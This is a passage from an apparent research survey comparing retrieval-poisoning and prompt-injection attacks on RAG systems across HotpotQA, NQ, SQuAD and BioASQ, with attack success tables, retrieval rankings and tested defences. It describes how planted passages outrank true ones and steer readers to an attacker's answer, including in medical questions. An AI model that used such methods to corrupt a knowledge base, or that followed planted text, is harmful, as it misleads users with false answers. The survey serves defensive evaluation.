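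To block these shortcuts, they copied the paragraph containing the answer, then changed the answer in the copy to something similar and replaced the name that connected the copy to the other paragraph. In the Warrier example, the copy described "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", a fictional IT company headquartered in Delhi. The copy doesn't contradict the right answer, because no paragraph describes Warrier as working at this company. These copies replaced ordinary distractors, so the model still received ten paragraphs.

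With four such copies for each paragraph that contained the answer, a standard model's exact match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Jiang and Bansal did not alter the comparison questions, which make up 21% of the development set, so the loss on the remaining questions was about 20 points.

The evidence that following the chain protects a model is less clear. A model designed to process the question in two steps lost 13 points, slightly less than the standard model. The standard model lost only 9 points when it was also trained to mark the supporting sentences, but the two-step model lost 14 with the same extra training. All of these models predate RAG with large language models.

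### False passages that need a true one

Dahal and Xiong tested whether an attack can work through the chain. In their split-knowledge probe, the planted passage, like the false one about Infosys, is meant to produce the attacker's answer only when the reader combines it with a true passage from the collection. They ran the reader on 311 HotpotQA questions prepared this way, with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither, keeping the other retrieved passages the same. An attack counted as a strict success if the attacker's answer appeared only when both passages were present.

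| Retriever and reader | Attacker's answer appeared | Planted passage was enough alone | Strict successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 27 of 311 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama 3 8B | 18 of 311 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 70B | 18 of 311 | 14 | 0 |

Retrieval explains some of the failures. With Contriever, the true and planted passages both reached the reader for only 149 of the 311 questions. But even among those, 7 strict successes is under 5%, whereas an ordinary PoisonedRAG passage by itself produced the attacker's answer for at least 57 of 100 HotpotQA questions with the same 8B model.

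The 70B model gave 111 exactly correct answers with clean passages, compared with 53 for the 8B model, but still had no strict successes. This suggests that the low rate is not simply due to the reader being bad at combining passages. A false passage about one link may also fail because the true passage about the same link contradicts it.

An attacker can plant both halves of a false chain instead of relying on true evidence. *RAG Safety* (2025) describes this for systems that search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. The attacker first tries to follow real links up to the last step and add a false one there. If the graph has too few suitable links, the attacker adds two false links that meet at a randomly chosen entity. For the Warrier question, one would run from Warrier to that entity and the other from the entity to Delhi. In an ordinary text collection,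 a single passage that answers the whole question can achieve the same result.

### The reader and the retriever tested separately

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how such whole-question passages affect the reader and the retriever. They used the PoisonedRAG questions and had a language model write both the false passages and "guiding" passages that supported the right answer.

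In the reader test, each model received one false passage and had to choose between the right answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know". A second version of the test used a sceptical prompt, which added options for saying that the passage was misleading and picking an answer anyway. The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly.

| Reader | HotpotQA: no passage | False passage | False passage, sceptical prompt | NQ: no passage | False passage | False passage, sceptical prompt |
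|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 37 | 25 | 91 | 48 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 43 | 75 | 92 | 33 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 47 | 78 | 94 | 58 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76 | 34 | 33 | 80 | 35 | 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83 | 39 | 43 | 90 | 49 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 23 | 69 | 92 | 49 | 87 |

When the reader's only passage is false, multi-hop questions are hardly more vulnerable than single-hop ones. On average, the false passage lowered accuracy by about 44 points on each benchmark. The models chose the attacker's answer for about 45% of HotpotQA questions and 41% of NQ questions, and abstained on some of the rest. Claude's accuracy on HotpotQA was so low because it abstained on 64% of the questions.

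The sceptical prompt helped GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude a great deal but made GPT-3.5 worse. It did little harm when the passage was true, since every model still answered at least 91% of HotpotQA questions correctly with a guiding passage. These results are better than those for the warning prompts described earlier, but a passage is easy to reject in a multiple-choice test because the right answer is among the options.

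The benchmarks differed much more in the retriever test. Su and colleagues planted five passages per question and counted how often one of them ranked above every real passage. They tested two versions of DPR, the dense retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues.

| Retriever | False passage first, HotpotQA | False passage first, NQ | Guiding passage first, HotpotQA | Guiding passage first, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
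| Contriever | 98% | 59% | 99% | 69% |
| Contriever, tuned on MS MARCO | 98% | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| ANCE | 97% | 66% | 99% | 69% |
| DPR-Single | 83% | 54% | 92% | 75% |
| DPR-Multi | 83% | 47% | 90% | 67% |

Planted passages probably rank well because they cover the whole question. A HotpotQA question often names things from two articles, and each real paragraph matches only part of it. Falsehood is not the reason, since guiding passages ranked first at least as often as false ones.

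When readers answered from ten retrieved passages per question, switching the retriever from Contriever to DPR-Single raised the average F1 from 51% to 62% on NQ but lowered it from 43% to 37% on HotpotQA. These averages cover six readers with the ordinary prompt. Su and colleagues' F1 combines accuracy over the answered questions with accuracy over all questions, unlike the usual F1, which is based on shared words. DPR-Single ranked fewer false passages first on HotpotQA, so its lower score there may be because it also found less of the true evidence.

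### One planted passage per question

In the CorruptRAG study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared attacks on HotpotQA and NQ with one planted passage per question and five retrieved passages. They used 100 questions from each benchmark, and a judge model decided whether the response contained the attacker's answer. These are the attack success rates, with the simpler of the two CorruptRAG versions:

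| Attack | Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 60% | 83% | 67% | 77% |
| | NQ | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 57% | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| | NQ | 75% | 67% | 56% | 57% |
| Prompt injection | HotpotQA | 88% | 95% | 78% | 93% |
| | NQ | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG | HotpotQA | 92% | 98% | 84% | 97% |
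| | NQ | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |

Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded more often on HotpotQA than on the other benchmark with all four readers. With GPT-4o-mini, its success rate was 83% on HotpotQA and 69% on the other benchmark, a gap only slightly larger than chance could produce with 100 questions per benchmark. The white-box version showed no consistent gap, and CorruptRAG's success rates were so high on both benchmarks that they left little room for a gap.

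The gap for prompt injection comes largely from retrieval, because the planted passage reached the reader for every HotpotQA question but only 90% of NQ questions. Retrieval can't explain the gap for black-box PoisonedRAG, whose passages reached the reader 100% of the time on HotpotQA and 99% on NQ. That gap must come from either how the reader handled the questions or what the other four passages contained.

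Rewording the question does not protect against the attack on HotpotQA. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question before the search, the retriever still returned every planted HotpotQA passage, and PoisonedRAG's ASR was 84%. On NQ, the share of planted passages retrieved fell to 91% and the ASR fell to 65%.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) argues that earlier attacks work well only on simple questions, which does not fit these results. Its attack, AuthChain, plants one document that covers every entity and relationship in the question and adds a recent date and an endorsement from an authoritative institution. Averaged over six readers, its ASR was 87.0% on HotpotQA and 77.8% on NQ. But the study measured success by string matching, which can overstate it on HotpotQA.

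### Yes/no and comparison questions

Comparison questions often name both possible answers, so a correct response may mention the wrong one. Suppose the question is whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC formed first, and the attacker wants "Iron Maiden". The response "AC/DC formed in 1973, two years before Iron Maiden" is correct, but string matching counts it as a successful attack. Yes/no questions have the short-target problem mentioned earlier, since "no" also matches "know".

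As described earlier, Llama 3 8B produced far more of these matches on HotpotQA than on NQ when the passages were clean. Dahal and Xiong found the same pattern with Mistral 7B, where the matches made up 19% of responses on HotpotQA and 5% on NQ. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still had 8% on HotpotQA. They did not break these matches down by question type, so comparison and yes/no questions are a plausible but unproven cause.

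Removing these matches reverses the ranking of the benchmarks in one test. With five planted passages and Llama 3 8B, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 HotpotQA responses and 92 NQ responses. Excluding cases where it also appeared with clean retrieval leaves 79 on HotpotQA and 90 on NQ. The judge found 77 endorsements on HotpotQA, with 10 more uncertain, and 59 on NQ, with 25 more uncertain, so this difference could also be small. With one planted passage, NQ had more endorsements, as shown earlier.

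The 14-point difference that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini does not have this problem. When they planted text that the retriever would return but that made no false claim, the attacker's answer appeared in only 1% of HotpotQA responses and 2% of NQ responses, with the same reader and judge.

### Why HotpotQA looks robust in *Magic Mushroom*

*Magic Mushroom* seems to show that multi-hop questions are harder to corrupt. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

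| Reader | Questions | No passages | Ten good passages | All passages bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 36.8 | 84.1 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 25.1 | 84.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NQ | 54.8 | 81.9 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | 47.7 | 90.9 | 65.9 |

With only bad passages, the 8B model scored twice as high on HotpotQA as it did with no passages, which would be hard to explain if the passages really were useless or false. Many of the altered passages probably still contained the right answer, because the language model that altered them received only the document and had to change key words or phrases. For NQ, it received the question and its answer and had to replace the answer. The untargeted edits to SQuAD paragraphs had the same weakness as the HotpotQA edits. The HotpotQA scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a reader resists a false answer.

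The study's comparison of different kinds of bad passage probably doesn't cover HotpotQA, because it includes noise levels of 10% and 90%, which otherwise appear only in the NQ tests. The study also overstates how quickly swapped answers do damage. Its evidence that 10% noise causes a significant loss is the score of Llama 3.1 8B with SKR, a method that first prompts the model to judge whether it needs retrieval, but that score fell only from 41.5 with no bad passages to 40.6.

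### Reasoning or retrieval

The amount of true evidence that reaches the reader seems to matter more than the extra reasoning step. Dahal and Xiong sorted their 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage by how much of the evidence marked in the dataset was still among the five retrieved passages:

| True evidence in the prompt | Questions | Attacker's answer appeared |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 21 | 10 (48%) |
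| Some of it | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None of it | 22 | 19 (86%) |

The groups are small and the counts include accidental matches, but the difference between some evidence and none is large. The reader received the complete chain for only about a fifth of the questions. For most of the others, even perfect reasoning over the passages could not have produced the right answer without parametric knowledge, which models often lack. In *One Shot Dominance*, GPT-3.5 could answer only 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions without passages.

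Planted passages also stand out more from the real ones on HotpotQA. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between retrieval scores. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer on HotpotQA, but only 32 of 64 on NQ. This fits the idea that real HotpotQA paragraphs tend to score lower in retrieval than a passage written to match the whole question.

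Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave the true answer the same advantage by adding five passages per question that supported it and having the retriever return ten passages instead of five. With GPT-4o-mini, the ASR of PoisonedRAG fell from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA and from 69% to 14% on NQ. An operator could not normally use this as a defence, because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows that HotpotQA questions are no easier to corrupt than NQ questions when the collection states their answers outright. Su and colleagues likewise found that adding guiding passages offset the damage, while adding more ordinary retrieved passages barely helped.

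HotpotQA's weakness therefore comes mainly from retrieval. A planted passage easily reaches the top of the results when it answers the whole question, and retrieval often misses part of the true evidence. The need to combine facts contributes indirectly, because the right answer requires two passages while the false one requires only one. How much this need contributes by itself is unknown because none of these experiments compared single-hop and multi-hop questions with all the necessary true evidence in the prompt.

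## How do biomedical questions in BioASQ fare?

When given only false passages, GPT-4o-mini answered 24% of BioASQ yes/no questions correctly in one experiment and 71% in another. The experiments differed in what the false passages claimed and in how the prompt described them.

### When every snippet is false

Bondarenko and Viehweger produced the lower figure. Without using a retriever, they had four models answer each of 1,350 yes/no and 1,050 free-form BioASQ questions under three conditions: without context, with the snippets that BioASQ's experts had marked in the abstracts, and with false versions of those snippets.

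The same four models also wrote the false snippets. For a yes/no question, the model rewrote the snippets to support the opposite answer. For a free-form question, it made up a wrong answer and then rewrote the snippets to fit. Each model answered from its own false snippets and from those of the other three. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the results for false snippets averaged over the four models that wrote them.

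| Model | Yes/no: no context | Correct snippets | False snippets | Free-form: no context | Correct snippets | False snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 95.7 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 64.4 | 13.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.5 | 95.0 | 19.8 | 36.9 | 61.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.1 | 95.1 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 65.3 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 94.9 | 23.8 | 40.7 | 63.9 | 14.3 |

With the two question types weighted equally, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate model both without context (65.1%) and with correct snippets (80.2%). Correct snippets made the models almost equally accurate. With false snippets, average accuracy was between 15.7% and 19.1%.

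This test is close to a worst case because all the context was false, and the models were told that they could assume it was accurate and should use as much of it as possible and present it as their own knowledge. A model that followed these instructions would get almost every question wrong, so we can't infer much from the results about whether the models could have spotted the errors if asked to.

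Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the false snippets than on which model answered the questions. With Llama's snippets, the four answering models got an average of 4.6% of yes/no questions and 3.4% of free-form questions right. With Gemma's, they got 33.8% and 22.1% right. For a given snippet writer and question type, the four models' scores were within about five points of each other in all but one case. Some of Gemma's rewrites may have left the right answer in place.

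The published ASR figures instead rank Gemma and Mixtral as the most effective writers of false snippets for free-form questions, but some of these figures do not fit the accuracies. For example, Gemma answered 35.4% of free-form questions correctly without context and only 3.6% with Llama's false snippets, so it must have lost about nine tenths of its correct answers, yet the published ASR for that pairing is 57.7%.

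### Yes/no against free-form answers

Replacing correct snippets with false ones reduced accuracy by a similar proportion on yes/no and free-form questions, between 75% and 81%. The drop in percentage points was larger on yes/no questions (71 to 75 points) than on free-form ones (about 50 points) because accuracy with correct snippets was higher on yes/no questions.

False text accounts for only part of the free-form shortfall. Even with the experts' own snippets, the models answered only 61% to 65% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer, of up to five sentences, had the same meaning as the expert's, so a correct answer that emphasised different details could be marked wrong.

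Yes/no results are easier to interpret. Accuracy was 20% to 24%, far below what guessing would give, so the errors came from following the snippets rather than from a lack of knowledge.

If a model rejects a passage's false answer to a yes/no question, the only answer left is the correct one. On a free-form question, the model can reject the false answer and still be unable to produce the true one. A warning about unreliable passages should therefore help more on yes/no questions, although Bondarenko and Viehweger did not test such a warning.

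### Mixed documents and a warning

Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, included a warning and varied the share of false documents. Their benchmark, MedRGB, contains 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ. They collected relevant documents for each question, and GPT-4o wrote a sub-question for each document to answer. GPT-4o then made false versions by changing the sub-question's answer and editing the document as little as possible to support the new answer.

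The prompt told the model that some documents might contain errors. The model had to check the document behind each sub-question, correct any error it found, and then answer the main question. These are the results with five documents, in percent:

| Correct documents out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 63.3 | 67.8 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
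| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | 70.6 | 76.1 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, accuracy | 68.3 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5, error detection | 28.8 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, error detection | 13.6 | 33.1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 81.4 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, error detection | 8.3 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 63.5 | 80.1 | 99.5 |

With no correct documents, GPT-4o-mini still answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. The warning may have helped, but the false documents were also weaker than the false snippets in the other study. Each contradicted the answer to a sub-question, which did not necessarily bear on the main question. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

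The detection figures suggest that the warning had little effect. The rate seems to count every correctly classified document, true or false, because it is highest when there are no errors to find. So only the first column, where every document is false, shows how well the models caught errors. GPT-4o-mini caught 13.6% of the false documents and Llama 3 caught 8.3%. GPT-3.5 caught the most, 28.8%, but it also misjudged about 12% of the documents when all were true.

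Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% and the other two models scored 82.9%. With five documents, GPT-4o-mini beat its no-retrieval score only when at least four were correct, and the other two models did so only when all five were. With ten documents, all three models beat their no-retrieval scores once six were correct. The comparison is approximate because the sub-questions made the task with documents more complicated.

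MedRGB also includes questions from medical exams, and false documents affected those much less. When the number of correct documents fell from five to zero, GPT-4o-mini lost 14.7 points on BioASQ and 18.6 on PubMedQA, another set of research questions. It lost one point on exam questions from the general benchmark MMLU and none on MedQA, which uses professional licensing exams. Exam questions often describe the patient in detail and draw on textbook knowledge, so the model may depend less on the documents.

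Ngo and colleagues conclude that models do better with false documents than with irrelevant ones, but only the test with irrelevant documents let models answer "insufficient information". When all five documents were irrelevant, GPT-4o-mini gave this answer for 90.0% of the BioASQ questions, and its accuracy was 9.4%. Its accuracy was low because it abstained so often, and a doctor may want it to abstain when the documents are irrelevant.

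### One planted document and an unknown question

Both of these studies put the false text straight into the prompt. In *MIRAGE*, the attacker plants a single document without knowing the user's question, and a retriever has to select it. The attacker uses simulated questions to rewrite a genuine document into a false version that should rank well and persuade the reader. *MIRAGE* shares its name with an unrelated medical benchmark, from which Ngo and colleagues took their questions.

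The BioASQ test used a collection of about 40,100 documents averaging 1,484 characters. Each of 1,000 trials consisted of adding one false document, asking the real BioASQ question, and then removing the document. The retriever returned five documents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer. In the single-fact version, the attacker aimed to change one claim. In the whole-document version, one planted document had to mislead the reader about any of the facts in the original.

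The published ASR covers only the trials in which the retriever returned the planted document. The last column shows this ASR multiplied by the retrieval rate, which is the share of all trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Attack | Planted document in top five | ASR when retrieved | Success over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | MIRAGE | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Single fact | PoisonedRAG | 69.6% | 56.3% | 39.2% |
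| Whole document | MIRAGE | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| Whole document | PoisonedRAG | 32.2% | 26.4% | 8.5% |

PoisonedRAG had to use the simulated questions here instead of the exact ones, so its results can't be compared with those on NQ and HotpotQA. The whole-document figures may more realistically show what an attacker could achieve without knowing what people will ask, and even the stronger attack succeeded less than a fifth of the time. But the collection was tiny compared with the more than 20 million abstracts in PubMed, so a planted document competed with far fewer others.

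Retrieving 20 documents instead of 5 did not make the attacks less successful overall. The ASR of the single-fact MIRAGE attack fell from 78.3% to 62.8%, because the false document had more true text around it. But the retriever returned the false document in 95.1% of trials instead of 75.7%, so the attack still succeeded in about 59% to 60% of all trials. PoisonedRAG's overall success rate also stayed at about 39% to 40%.

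When four extra documents in the collection stated the correct answer in different words, the ASR of the single-fact attack fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. Supporting passages were far more effective against PoisonedRAG in the HotpotQA and NQ tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, but their system also returned more passages, and the attack was less persuasive to begin with.

A warning in the prompt lowered the ASR only to 73.1%. It told GPT-4o-mini to prefer internally consistent documents that agreed with well-established facts, and to ignore any instructions inside them. MIRAGE's documents contain no instructions and read like ordinary abstracts, so the warning gave the model little basis for rejecting them.

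### How easily planted text reaches the top

*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested retrieval across 225 combinations of medical collection, retriever, question set and planted text. Each planted document contained the user's question and some unrelated text, such as invented personal data or a false passage about a trivia question. An attack counted as successful if the planted document ranked in the top two. The study did not generate answers from the retrieved documents, so its success rates do not show how many answers would have changed.

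For the 618 BioASQ yes/no questions, the success rates averaged over the five kinds of planted text were:

| Collection | MedCPT (biomedical) | SPECTER (scientific) | Contriever (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical textbooks | 95% | 97% | 62% |
| StatPearls, a clinical reference | 88% | 90% | 59% |
| PubMed sample | 87% | 89% | 59% |

Retrievers trained on scientific or biomedical text returned the planted document far more often than the general retriever did. The similarity between the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the ten figures for MedCPT and Contriever are identical in both collections. This is unlikely to be chance and may be a reporting error.

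Xian and colleagues explain the high rates by what happens to a text's list of numbers when it combines the question with something else. Let f(q) be the list for the question and f(q + p) the list for the question followed by text p. Adding p shifts the list by some amount v. They found that if p is not very similar to the question, v is roughly at right angles to f(q), which makes the dot product f(q) · v close to zero. So

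f(q) · f(q + p) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

and the planted document scores almost as high as the question would against itself. Genuine passages score much lower. With Contriever, the average BioASQ question scored 4.4 against itself and 1.02 against the five best textbook passages. With MedCPT, the scores were 124 and 64.3.

This doesn't explain why Contriever was the safest of the three on BioASQ, since it had the wider relative gap between the two scores. Question length probably matters. Contriever ranked the planted document in the top two for almost every MedQA question, and many of those questions describe a patient at length. BioASQ questions average only 57 characters, so the added text makes up more of the planted document and can move it further from the question. Xian and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the high rates on PubMedQA, whose questions are also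 longer.

When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the planted documents still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time in most combinations, so an attacker doesn't need to know a question's exact wording.

### Misleading health pages from the web

BioASQ experiments use false text written by a model, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) also used real web pages and news articles that human assessors had judged harmful. Its 49 questions ask whether treatments work. Of these, 22 are about COVID-19 and 27 are about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Each prompt contained a single document, and another model checked whether the response took the correct position.

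| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| False text written from scratch by a model | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

A real harmful page more than halved GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions, and text that a language model wrote to support the wrong answer almost eliminated correct answers. Adding helpful evidence alongside the harmful text preserved much of the models' accuracy. As with the false snippets in BioASQ, accuracy fell most when the prompt contained nothing true.

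Both models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than those about other topics. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid more attention to COVID-19 in training because misinformation about it was so widespread. The difference may also come partly from the documents, which were news articles for COVID-19 and general web pages for the other questions. Each group also had so few questions that a handful of unusual ones could have a large effect.

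The user's assumptions also affected accuracy. When GPT-4.1 received a harmful page about a general health question, it was right 50.9% of the time if the question's wording favoured the correct answer and 32.6% if it favoured an incorrect one. BioASQ questions are neutral, so tests on them don't measure this effect.

Some medical studies use "counterfactual" for a different kind of error. In *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), it means that the retrieved examples have the wrong labels. Mislabelling all of them lowered F1 from 91.2% to 58.5% on a test of whether one biomedical statement follows from another, but made no difference on a test of recognising drug side effects. These results are weak evidence about question answering with corrupted passages, because the study did not include BioASQ and tested wrong labels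 rather than false passages.

### Synonyms, long abstracts and conflicting findings

Biomedical names have many forms, which can help or hinder an attacker. The answer to BioASQ's question about spina bifida is valproate, but an abstract may call the drug valproic acid, sodium valproate or VPA. An attacker who replaces only one of these names leaves the right answer in the passage, as happened with "Charleston" on TriviaQA. But a true abstract that uses a different name from the question may rank below a planted one that repeats the question's wording. None of these experiments measured the effect of synonyms.

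The results in *MIRAGE* do not show that longer documents protect against false claims. The paper argues for using BioASQ because its documents are over five times as long as HotpotQA's, so a false claim has to compete with more surrounding text. But the single-fact attack had an ASR of 95.8% on financial reports averaging 3,973 characters, well above the 78.3% on BioASQ. On accounts of news events averaging 8,295 characters, the ASR was 74.8%. The retriever returned the planted document less often on BioASQ than on the other two datasets, but BioASQ's collection was also more than ten times as large.

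Medical studies often disagree for legitimate reasons, such as different patients or doses, and a new trial can overturn an accepted result. This may be the most important difference between medical questions and trivia, but BioASQ leaves it out by avoiding controversial questions. A model that discounts unfamiliar claims will therefore usually be right on BioASQ, but outside the benchmark it could reject a correct new finding.

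A model can also mistake a planted falsehood for a legitimate update. In a demonstration from *MIRAGE*, GPT-5 with extended reasoning received a true Reuters report alongside a false page about a plane crash that cited invented official sources. It identified the conflict but preferred the false page because of those sources, and suggested that the Reuters figures were early accounts. A false abstract written as if it superseded older trials could mislead a model in the same way.

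The best response to such questions may be to describe the disagreement, but Bondarenko and Viehweger's yes/no tests counted any answer other than "yes" or "no" as wrong.

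## Do the benchmarks still differ when the test is the same?

Most of the results for TriviaQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA and BioASQ come from separate experiments, each with its own reader, false text and scoring. Any of these differences in setup could explain a difference between two benchmarks. A few studies have run the same procedure on several benchmarks, which removes some of this uncertainty.

### The same attacks on SQuAD, HotpotQA and NQ

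RAG Security Bench, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, applies 13 attacks to SQuAD, HotpotQA, NQ, MS MARCO and BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions. For each type of attack, they used the filter described earlier to choose 100 target questions per benchmark. Contriever retrieves five passages and GPT-4o-mini answers from them. The same model also proposes the attacker's answers, writes PoisonedRAG's false text and judges the responses. Judging by the published retrieval scores, each attack planted five passages per question.

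These are the attack success rates for six attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer:

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 81% | 91% | 65% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 79% | 89% | 68% |
| AGGD, white-box | 51% | 82% | 91% | 68% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
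| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 88% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

AGGD is a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG with a more efficient way of choosing words that raise a passage's rank.

The first three attacks worked best on SQuAD and worst on NQ. With 100 questions per benchmark, the 29-point gap between SQuAD and NQ under black-box PoisonedRAG is far too large to be chance, while the 10-point gap between SQuAD and HotpotQA is borderline. The last three attacks succeeded so often on all three benchmarks that their results show little difference between the benchmarks.

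The drops in accuracy follow the same order as the success rates. Black-box PoisonedRAG lowered accuracy from 93% to 8% on SQuAD, from 92% to 13% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 27% on NQ. These figures are less reliable than the success rates, because GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge of correctness in Dahal and Xiong's audit.

Attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer were also least successful on NQ. Planting an instruction to refuse worked on 85% of NQ questions and 100% of HotpotQA and SQuAD questions. Retrieval probably explains much of that gap, since planted passages filled 75% of the five retrieval slots on NQ and over 90% on the other two.

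Black-box PoisonedRAG's passages made up 96% of the retrieved passages on NQ, 100% on HotpotQA and 95% on SQuAD, so the reader model received almost no genuine text on any of them. Retrieval therefore does not explain the gap between these benchmarks, which must come from the questions, the reader model's prior knowledge, or how convincing the false text was.

The quality of the false text affects how often the attack succeeds. PoisonedRAG rewrites a passage until a model gives the attacker's answer from it, up to a maximum number of tries, and GPT-4o-mini often reached that limit without succeeding. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages instead, the success rate on NQ rose from 62% to 84% with the same reader. This 22-point rise is larger than the 19-point gap between NQ and HotpotQA. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried other writer models only on NQ, so it is unclear how much the success rates on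 the other benchmarks would have risen, though SQuAD's could have risen by only nine points. The ranking of the benchmarks may therefore partly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini could write false passages for each set of questions.

### What happens when the collection repeats the right answer

Zhang, Xin and colleagues then made the correct answers more common in the collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote either 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and each text began with the question itself. The attacks stayed the same, and so did the number of passages retrieved. For black-box PoisonedRAG, the results were:

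| Benchmark | Correct texts added | Poisoned share of the top five | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0 | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| NQ | 5 | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| NQ | 30 | 19% | 3% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 0 | 100% | 81% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 50% | 20% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 30 | 18% | 5% | 88% |
| SQuAD | 0 | 95% | 91% | 8% |
| SQuAD | 5 | 44% | 21% | 52% |
| SQuAD | 30 | 12% | 4% | 89% |

The retriever selected correct and poisoned texts at about the same rate, as one would expect when both kinds open with the exact question. With five poisoned texts and five correct ones, the poisoned texts made up half the candidates and filled roughly half the retrieved places. With five poisoned texts and thirty correct ones, they made up 14% of the candidates and filled between 12% and 19% of the places.

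When the top five passages were split roughly evenly between correct and false texts, the reader still gave the correct answer at least twice as often as the attacker's on every benchmark, and almost six times as often on NQ. Its parametric knowledge may have favored the correct answer, or the false texts may have been weaker. More persuasive passages were more effective against correct texts. With five correct texts added, the rewritten CorruptRAG passages still succeeded on 50% of NQ questions, 47% of HotpotQA questions and 65% of SQuAD questions.

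The benchmarks still differed in robustness when the number of added texts was the same. The gap between SQuAD and NQ under PoisonedRAG shrank from 29 points to 10, but the attack was still almost twice as likely to succeed on SQuAD. With 30 added texts, both rates were so close to zero that the comparison means little.

Ordinary repetition would also give less protection than it did in the experiment. Real passages that repeat a fact rarely begin with the user's question, so they would compete less well against planted ones. In the original NQ collection, the top five passages usually included only one that supported the right answer. Retrieving more passages there did little against most attacks, because the extra ones seldom contained the answer.

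Zhang, Xin and colleagues counted supporting passages only on NQ, so their study does not show how naturally redundant SQuAD or HotpotQA is. SQuAD probably has little redundancy in this set-up. Its collection combines HotpotQA's 5.2 million texts, which are opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with about 21,000 texts from SQuAD. A detail from the middle of an article may well appear in only one of these texts.

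### When redundancy can explain a gap

Answer redundancy can protect a system only if some of the true passages reach the reader. It is therefore a poor explanation for the original gap between SQuAD and NQ in RAG Security Bench, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. It should matter much more when an attacker corrupts only a few passages.

Weller and colleagues found that FiD was 37 points more accurate on TriviaQA than on NQ with one poisoned article, but only 11 points more accurate with 100, when few true statements were left in the passages. The 26-point difference most likely comes from true passages that remained when only one article was poisoned. If so, redundancy accounts for roughly 26 of the 37 points, which would make it the main reason for TriviaQA's advantage under a light attack.

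An experiment with one planted passage and another with five can therefore rank benchmarks differently, even with the same reader.

### All four benchmarks, scored for faithfulness

Kim and colleagues come closest to a common test, because their data include all four benchmarks in the MRQA format, along with NQ and two others. Every question comes with four contexts:

1. The original context contains the right answer.
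2. The conflicting context is the same text with the answer replaced by a different one, which Llama 3 70B proposed.
3. The random context comes from an unrelated example.
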